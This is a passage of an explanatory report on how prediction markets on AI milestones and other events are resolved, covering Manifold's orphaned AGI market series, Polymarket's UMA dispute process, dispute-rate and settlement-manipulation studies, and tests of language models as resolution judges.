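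| Manifold, by Lovre | Gold score by a model the public could use before the contest | 10,000 mana | NO on 29 July 2025 |
| Polymarket, 2025 | A gold medal, with two AI competitions as sources | About $1 million | NO, to judge by the last trades |
| Polymarket, 2026 | The same | About $10,000 by August 2026 | Open, with YES at 15 to 22 cents |

Lovre's market and Polymarket's both resolved NO, but for different reasons. Lovre's question was narrower, and NO was the correct answer to it. Polymarket's title referred to a gold medal in general, so a reader who saw only the title and the NO would have a false belief about what happened in July 2025.

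The comparison holds the technology constant, which makes it better evidence than most anecdotes about prediction markets. It still can't show how often rules fail, because people rarely write about the many markets that resolve without an argument. Christiano's success as a judge also doesn't show that letting a participant decide a bet is generally wise. He was unusually careful, and the result was clear enough that he didn't have to use most of his clauses. If both systems had scored 34 because of a disputed deduction, the same arrangement might have looked much worse.

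### A series without its author

Everybody in the olympiad markets at least agreed on what a score of 35 was. A set of 25 Manifold markets on AGI had a vaguer subject, and then lost the person who was meant to interpret it. Traders bet on whether AGI will arrive before each year from 2024 to 2048. One of the markets, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, had 316 traders and 230,000 mana of trading by the spring of 2025. All the markets share a one-paragraph definition of AGI as AI that can in theory do any intellectual task a human can, including the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". The system must also be "created and publicly announced" before the deadline.

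Early on, a trader asked the author how anyone would track this. The author replied that no existing list of criteria seemed right and promised to write one if none turned up. The list never appeared, and around March 2025 a moderator called dreev reported that the author had deleted their account.

Dreev asked the traders what to do, and each proposal met an objection:

- The markets could copy a question based on a demanding Turing test, either on Metaculus or on Manifold itself. Traders replied that such a test doesn't require quick learning, and that developers train their models not to deceive people, so a model might fail it a year or two after reaching AGI. If nobody ran the test, they would be betting on when somebody did.
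- The markets could adopt the "drop-in remote worker" standard. One trader thought an AI might do a remote employee's job without learning from experience, and so meet the new rule without meeting the old one.
- Moderators could annul the whole series and let people start again with better rules. Others objected that annulment would take back profits that traders had already made.
- Moderators could leave the text alone. One trader thought the criteria were clear enough and saw no reason to change them because the author had left.

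The last proposal has some appeal, but it wasn't enough, because the traders could not agree on whether a model that keeps extensive notes "learns from experience". One thought that note-taking might satisfy the definition, while another thought that no deployed model had the required ability. Evaluators who apply Hendrycks and colleagues' definition face the same disagreement over memory storage, which counts for ten points under that definition.

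The moderator dreev was betting heavily on NO and repeatedly warned traders of the resulting bias towards strict criteria. A trader called Primer asked for moderators without positions in any related market. Primer also wanted dreev to notify traders across the whole series of any proposal, since people who had bet on 2031 had the same rights as those who had bet on 2026. Some traders, Primer noticed, were already betting on which substitute the moderators would choose. Until the moderators, who were site volunteers, chose one, prices partly reflected traders' predictions of that choice.

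The decision came months later, on 2 November 2025, when another moderator, Stralor, added a note to the rules. The note, which appears on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, makes a different market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, the baseline for the series. That market centres on the drop-in remote worker and seems to be one that dreev started and recommended in the earlier discussion. If it resolves NO for a given year and every year before it, the corresponding market in the series also resolves NO. If it resolves YES, the moderators "dig into the nitty gritty".

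This makes NO easy to establish and YES harder than before, because a system has to qualify in the baseline market and then pass a second review. If a system that really is AGI has an 80% chance of passing each stage, independently, it has a 64% chance of producing a YES. The arrangement is reasonable for a definition this vague, since most years will end without a serious candidate and moderators can settle those quickly. But it postpones the argument about learning from experience until a year with a serious candidate, when the answer could change the outcome.

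Traders seem to have noticed the change of judge. The price for AGI before 2027 was 19% in the spring of 2025 and 5% in a copy from 2026. Asked about an earlier part of the fall, one trader blamed fading excitement about new models, then noticed that the fall had begun before OpenAI released o3. Another suggested that people had realised the author was gone and that moderators would be "predictably more conservative". The price would also fall as time passed, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the author's absence.

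The definition will not get easier to apply. In February 2026 a trader posted a Nature article arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. An account run by three instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which trades on the site, argued the opposite, citing its own lack of lasting memory. If a laboratory announces AGI next year, both sides will be able to quote the author's definition, and the author will not be there to clarify it.

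## Dispute records and tests of AI systems as judges

Estimating how often people contest a resolution requires records of many markets rather than reports of individual cases. The best records come from Polymarket, because challenges to its resolutions go through a public blockchain.

### How Polymarket settles a contested market

Polymarket leaves most outcomes to UMA, a blockchain project with its own token. UMA runs an "optimistic oracle", a service that accepts an answer about the outside world unless somebody objects. In its documentation as of late November 2026, Polymarket sets out these steps:

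1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market resolves, and the proposer gets back the bond plus a reward.
3. After a first dispute, the question resets. Someone makes a new proposal, and another challenge period begins.
4. After a second dispute, people have 24 to 48 hours to submit evidence in UMA's chat channels. Holders of UMA tokens then vote, which takes about 48 hours.

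A resolution takes about two hours if it is uncontested and four to six days if it goes to a vote. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond.

The reset stops obviously mistaken disputes from slowing a market, according to Polymarket's *uma-ctf-adapter*, a guide to the software that connects the two systems. One trader with $750 can delay a clear result by a few hours, but not by a week. If somebody risks a second bond, the disagreement is more likely to be real.

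The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited UMA's new software for Polymarket in July and found that, after a reset, token holders still vote on the first disputed proposal, but only the second round determines how the market settles. Token holders could therefore decide that the answer was NO a few days after an unchallenged second proposal had settled the market as YES. OpenZeppelin describes this as intended, since the older software worked the same way.

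Proposers and voters can answer yes, no, unknown or too early, according to 0xkowloon's *Market Resolution*. "Unknown" splits the money 50–50, so every share pays 50 cents. Someone who bought YES at 10 cents gains 40 cents a share, and someone who bought NO at 90 cents loses 40. Annulment on Manifold instead returns stakes.

"Too early" is for a question that people can't answer yet but should be able to answer eventually. UMA's example is a game that has not finished. Nobody gets paid on this answer, and the question goes back for another proposal. If AdamK's market ran on Polymarket, a proposal of NO for the answer 2027 would be too early until the six-month window for scores closed. OpenZeppelin notes that the software doesn't limit how long a question can stay unresolved this way.

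According to OpenZeppelin, UMA's managers can restrict proposals to approved accounts, although Polymarket writes in its documentation that anyone can propose an outcome. The managers can also change the bond and the challenge period for a single question.

Voting can't fix every badly designed market. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, mention a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. The organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market allowed only one answer to be true. A market on the best AI model would have the same problem if two models tied and the rules had no tie-break.

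### Voters who may hold shares

Under this procedure, UMA token holders can vote on markets in which they own shares. The best-known complaint concerns a market with more than $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and other outlets called this a suit, according to *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an a16z crypto essay by the political economist Andrew Hall. The token holders decided on NO.

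Hall considers it a serious problem that large token holders resolve contracts they have bet on, because even a fair vote then looks suspect. Miller (2026) reports in *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution* that almost 20% of judges have a financial tie to the outcome, but a two-minute article for investors is weak support for that figure. Saguillo and colleagues also say that large token holders can influence resolutions. Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a new lawsuit in July 2026 alleged the whole process is open to manipulation.

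*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the suit vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) summarises a more general defence. Voters commit to their answers before seeing anyone else's, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens. Buying enough tokens to control a vote is meant to cost more than an attacker could gain.

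This defence works better against an outsider who would have to buy the tokens than against someone who already owns a large share of them. The penalty also doesn't help much with vague questions because, like a flat reward for agreement, it favours whoever predicts the other votes. None of these sources includes a count of the votes swung by holders with a stake in the outcome, so the size of the problem is unknown.

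### How often people dispute a resolution

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets listed between January 2023 and May 2026. For 529,408 of them, a log records whether anyone formally challenged a proposed outcome. Someone did in 1,634 of those markets (0.31%). The challenged markets were unusually large, accounting for 8.6% of the money traded in the logged group.

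The rate depends heavily on where the answer comes from:

| Source that settles the market | Markets | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| Only the market's own description | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

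The highest dispute rate is nearly fifty times the lowest, but the highest is based on only 18 disputes and the lowest on about three. The comparison between markets that rely on sports officials and markets with no identifiable source is much more reliable, and those rates still differ by a factor of almost seven. Markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word had a dispute rate of 1.64%. A market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI looks more like these than like a market on a football score.

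Disputed markets could differ from the rest only because more of them are about politics and fewer are about tennis. To allow for this, Mahrous and Di Pietro compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, the same type of source and the same quarter of listing. This gave them 6,520 markets for comparison. They report differences in odds, which for events this rare are almost the same as differences in probability.

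Reading difficulty was measured in American school grades, calculated from the length of words and sentences. Each additional grade was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute (95% interval 14% to 34%). If that held across the range, a rule written five grades higher would have about 2.8 times the odds (1.23⁵), or a dispute risk of about 0.9% compared with the average of 0.31%.

Mahrous and Di Pietro estimated the effect of source type on disputes separately, adjusting for topic and quarter, because the matched markets had the same type of source. The odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets with no source they could identify as for markets with a mechanical feed. Markets whose source was paywalled or otherwise restricted had fewer disputes than those with a free public source. This may be because professional data are more precise, or because fewer traders can look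 up the figure and object to it.

**Clauses for unusual cases.** Markets with at least one clause for unusual cases, such as ties or postponements, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute compared with markets without one. But among markets with a clause, those that covered more contingencies had lower odds (odds ratio 0.25). Mahrous and Di Pietro think that writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, a single clause is a sign of a risky question, while thorough coverage may reduce the risk. The first figure therefore doesn't show that leaving the clauses out is safer.

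These are all associations. A complicated subject leads to complicated prose and also gives people more to argue about, so shortening the sentences might not prevent disputes. The matching also didn't control for trading volume, and a larger market has more people with a reason to risk $750 on a dispute.

Mahrous and Di Pietro found that an apparent link between vague wording and heavier trading mostly reflected the type of market. In a comparison of related markets, phrases such as "credible reporting" were associated with far more trading, with a coefficient of 6.29 on a logarithmic scale. But the phrases were standard text that appeared almost only on the main market for each event. Among markets of the same kind, the coefficient fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest experiments in which a platform varies the text.

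### Why nobody can pick out the disputes in advance

Mahrous and Di Pietro also trained a model to rank markets by their risk of dispute, using only what was known at listing. Given a random disputed market and a random undisputed one, the model rates the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time. But disputes are so rare that almost all the markets near the top of the ranking are undisputed. The model's average precision, a measure of how many of the flagged markets really are disputed, is 0.012, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would get 0.003.

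If Polymarket's staff reviewed the 5% of logged markets ranked riskiest, they would read about 26,500 rules and find about 450 that people later disputed, or one in every 59. They would miss nearly three quarters of all disputes. The ranking could help a platform decide which rules to spend time editing, but it can't identify which particular market will be disputed.

The dispute rate for AI questions is unknown because Mahrous and Di Pietro have no separate category for them. Their overall rate of 0.31% is a poor substitute because it comes largely from sports results and short-term price bets, and AI milestones tend to need more interpretation. Counting the AI markets separately would be easy, but the result might be imprecise. If 1,000 of them produced ten disputes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

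Disputes are also an imperfect measure of errors, because traders can challenge a correct resolution, and a wrong one counts as undisputed if nobody notices it within two hours. A market whose rule misleads nearly everyone can still resolve without a challenge, provided the traders eventually read the rule.

### Clarifications and changing counts

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructs the process from blockchain records of 185,550 questions and finds 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among 140,582, or 0.4%, and Kota gives about 1.5% for UMA's proposals in general. These figures don't really conflict, because they count different things and nearly three quarters of Mahrous and Di Pietro's markets date from 2026, when Polymarket was listing huge numbers of short, repetitive contracts.

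After a first dispute, the typical wait for a second proposal was 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the software version, so the reset adds little delay when the answer is clear.

Nechepurenko's records also include 1,549 clarifications that market creators made to their rules, some of which applied to more than one request to UMA. In 83% of the 1,711 pairings of a clarification with a request, the creator clarified the rules after the request had opened but before anyone proposed an outcome. In the newer versions of the software, the typical gap between the opening of a request and the first proposed outcome was two to nine days.

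Most clarifications thus arrived before anyone had formally claimed an answer, which is better than changing the text during a dispute. But people may already have held shares, and Nechepurenko could not measure when the underlying event became known. These data therefore don't show whether a creator clarified "released" the day before a model launch or the day after.

Polymarket says that a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". This limit is sensible, but someone has to decide what the intent was. According to OpenZeppelin, the new software keeps clarifications in a separate list, leaves the original rules unchanged, and relies on voters to take every update into account immediately.

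### Moving the number that settles a market

Besides arguing about a fact, traders can try to change it. Hall mentions a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the outcome. The most detailed evidence comes from bets on the price of Bitcoin.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds and push its price up to the starting level or higher. They may lose a little money on the Bitcoin, but they collect the full $1 on the contract.

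After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net orders in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The rise was almost four times as large when the bet was close to even, and a small price change could decide it, as in other periods. The price then partly reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news about Bitcoin would have had a lasting effect.

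Dai and colleagues then looked at the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading, about 1,600 periods. When this trading went against a side priced at a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Over two months, a group of 821 accounts, out of some 243,000, made $8.2 million in these periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

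In August 2026 Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, and it soon used the average over the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price for ten seconds moves that average only a sixth as much as it moves the price itself. Dai and colleagues applied their method to the 79 days before the change and identified 921 accounts that had together made $7.4 million. In the 79 days after it, those accounts made $8,000.

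The fall in profits slightly overstates the effect, because Dai and colleagues identify manipulators by their winnings, and any group of past winners includes some who were lucky and would have done worse later anyway. More convincing evidence is that the remaining last-second pushes stopped changing outcomes. Pushes against the favoured side now succeed no more often than chance movements do in normal periods. The fifteen-minute version of the contract had shown almost no manipulation even before the change.

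Markets that resolve based on an AI leaderboard at noon on one day have the same weakness, but a 60-second average would not fix it. Bitcoin's price recovers after a push because other traders respond, while votes for an AI model stay in its score until the operator finds and removes them. An average over several weeks would work better because it would reduce the effect of a late burst of votes and give the operator time to investigate.

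### Three tests of language models as judges

A language model with a search engine takes minutes to settle a question and can't own tokens, whereas voting takes days and needs people who have no stake in the result. Wen and colleagues and Kota have each tested how well models settle questions, and so has *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

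| Test | Questions | What counted as correct | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | UMA's final decision | 89.6% |
| Kota | 1,189 Kalshi questions | Kalshi's decision | 83.4% |
| Bosse and colleagues | 100 questions written by AI | An expert forecaster's check | 96% |

The percentages reflect the choice of questions more than they show which system is best. Bosse and colleagues' system wrote 14,073 questions, and other AI agents then discarded all but 1,499. One condition for keeping a question was that an agent would "very certainly" be able to resolve it. A score of 96% on questions selected this way cannot be assumed to hold for a rule like AdamK's.

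Wen and colleagues used harder material, but they measured agreement with UMA, so a model that sided with the BBC in the dispute over Zelensky's suit would have counted as wrong. They asked each model three times and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA most often, while an OpenAI search model agreed only 71% of the time. They told the models to use only information from before the vote, but that doesn't reliably stop a model with web search from reading about the result, which may account for some of the agreement.

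All the models in these tests are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer reasoning mistakes. But many of the failures had causes that a better model might not remove.

### How the models failed

Kota gave DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and a small OpenAI model the same ten search results for each question and required a YES or NO answer. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. The individual models were right 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering NO.

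Missing evidence was a common problem. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. Powell did, but none of the ten articles mentioned it, so all three models answered NO. Another question asked whether the S&P 500 would pass 6,700, and the models had only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. They treated the absence of a report as proof that the event hadn't happened, rather than as a gap in their data.

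In other cases the models had the evidence but misread it. One question was whether the word "Star" appears on a Taylor Swift album, meaning in the lyrics, but one model interpreted it as being about a performer called Star. On a question about cuts to Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes, all three models found figures that added up to more than the threshold but answered NO because no article confirmed that the bill had become law.

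A majority vote among the three models helped very little. The majority would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' errors had been independent, but it was right 83% of the time because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek was wrong.

Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy was only 76%, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to accept their mistakes, but the paper's figures don't support this. The models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two, which can't explain a gap of about 80 questions. The models must already have done worse before any debate, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

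Agreement between the models was much more useful for identifying doubtful answers. When all three agreed and were highly confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. On the rest, the majority was right only about 70% of the time. Kota therefore proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the others to people. Kota used the same questions to set the confidence cut-off and to measure accuracy, so the cut-off needs to be tested on new ones.

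Bosse and colleagues had a different problem: their models hardly ever annulled a question. They used three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and added a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, when the three disagreed. The human expert found that three of the 100 checked questions should have been annulled, for instance because a government shutdown had stopped data collection. The system caught one of the three. The other two errors were an incorrect YES and an incorrect NO.

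The system annulled five of the 1,499 questions, and Opus made all five decisions. Gemini tended to accept the short extracts on a search page without checking whether the rule allowed that source. Only 100 questions were checked, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

### Models that can settle disputes but not foresee them

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues gave models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events and asked which ones people would dispute. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that the wording of a rule matters little and that disputes come mostly from messy events and conflicting reports.

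That conclusion seems too strong. GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, so reversing all of its answers would have given 60% accuracy, better than any model in the test. The text evidently contained some information, but GPT-4o interpreted it backwards. Perhaps it treated careful clauses about unusual cases as a sign that a question was safe, when Mahrous and Di Pietro found that they often mark a risky one. Their ranking would correspond to roughly 70% accuracy on a balanced test like this one, but it used topics and listing details as well as wording, and it had learned from past disputes, while Wen and colleagues' models had only twelve examples.

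### Fixing the model and the prompt when a market opens

Hall proposes that a market's creator name the AI judge before trading begins and record the exact version of the model, the prompt and the permitted sources on a blockchain. Anyone could inspect them, and people who disliked the arrangement would not trade. At settlement, the same model would run with the same prompt, and its answer would determine who got paid.

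The main attraction is that nobody could change the rule or choose a more favorable judge after seeing the evidence. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but argues that it "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". Traders who know its tendencies can allow for them in the price. Hall also concedes that people could plant stories in the sources the model uses, or try to influence its training data long in advance, and that trading would fragment if every market used a different judge. The essay appeared on the site of a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency companies, and Hall works with the firm's research lab.

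A predictable judge is enough to make a bet fair, but does not guarantee that the price is informative. If all traders know that a judge answers NO whenever search results contain little information, none of them has a reason to complain, but the price will understate the chance that the milestone is reached.

AI questions can also stay open for a long time. A judge chosen for AdamK's market in October 2025 might have to run in 2035, and its developer could have shut it down by then. A model with downloadable weights would avoid that problem, but traders and companies could then run the judge privately, testing different wordings of an announcement until one produced a YES.

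### An AI judging claims about AI

Hall argues that a language model is neutral because it has no money at stake, but the company that trained it may have a great deal at stake. For example, Google's Gemini might decide whether a system from OpenAI, a rival, had reached AGI. Using a fixed version of Gemini would stop Google from adjusting the judge later, but would not remove any bias it already had. A neutral developer is hard to find because most of the companies that make the best judges are competing for the milestone. A panel of models from several companies would be fairer, although Kota's results suggest that its members would often make the same mistakes.

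A fixed judge would also have no information about the systems it had to assess except search results, and in the first days after a release most results repeat the developer's claims. A judge that accepts search extracts at face value, as Gemini did in Bosse and colleagues' test, could easily settle a question with a self-reported score that the rule excludes. For o3 on FrontierMath, that score would have been 25% instead of about 10%.

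Deciding whether an evaluation is "credibly commensurate" is even harder, because the judge would have to compare two sets of tests and decide whether an evaluator had been too generous about memory or natural speech. None of the three studies tested anything like this. Kota's set has only ten questions on science and technology, and the majority vote was right on six of them. Bosse and colleagues do not list AI among their topics.

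Automation would save little time on questions about AGI. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question by hand. That is a lot of work for a platform with hundreds of thousands of markets, but not for a question on AGI that somebody has to decide a few times in nine years.
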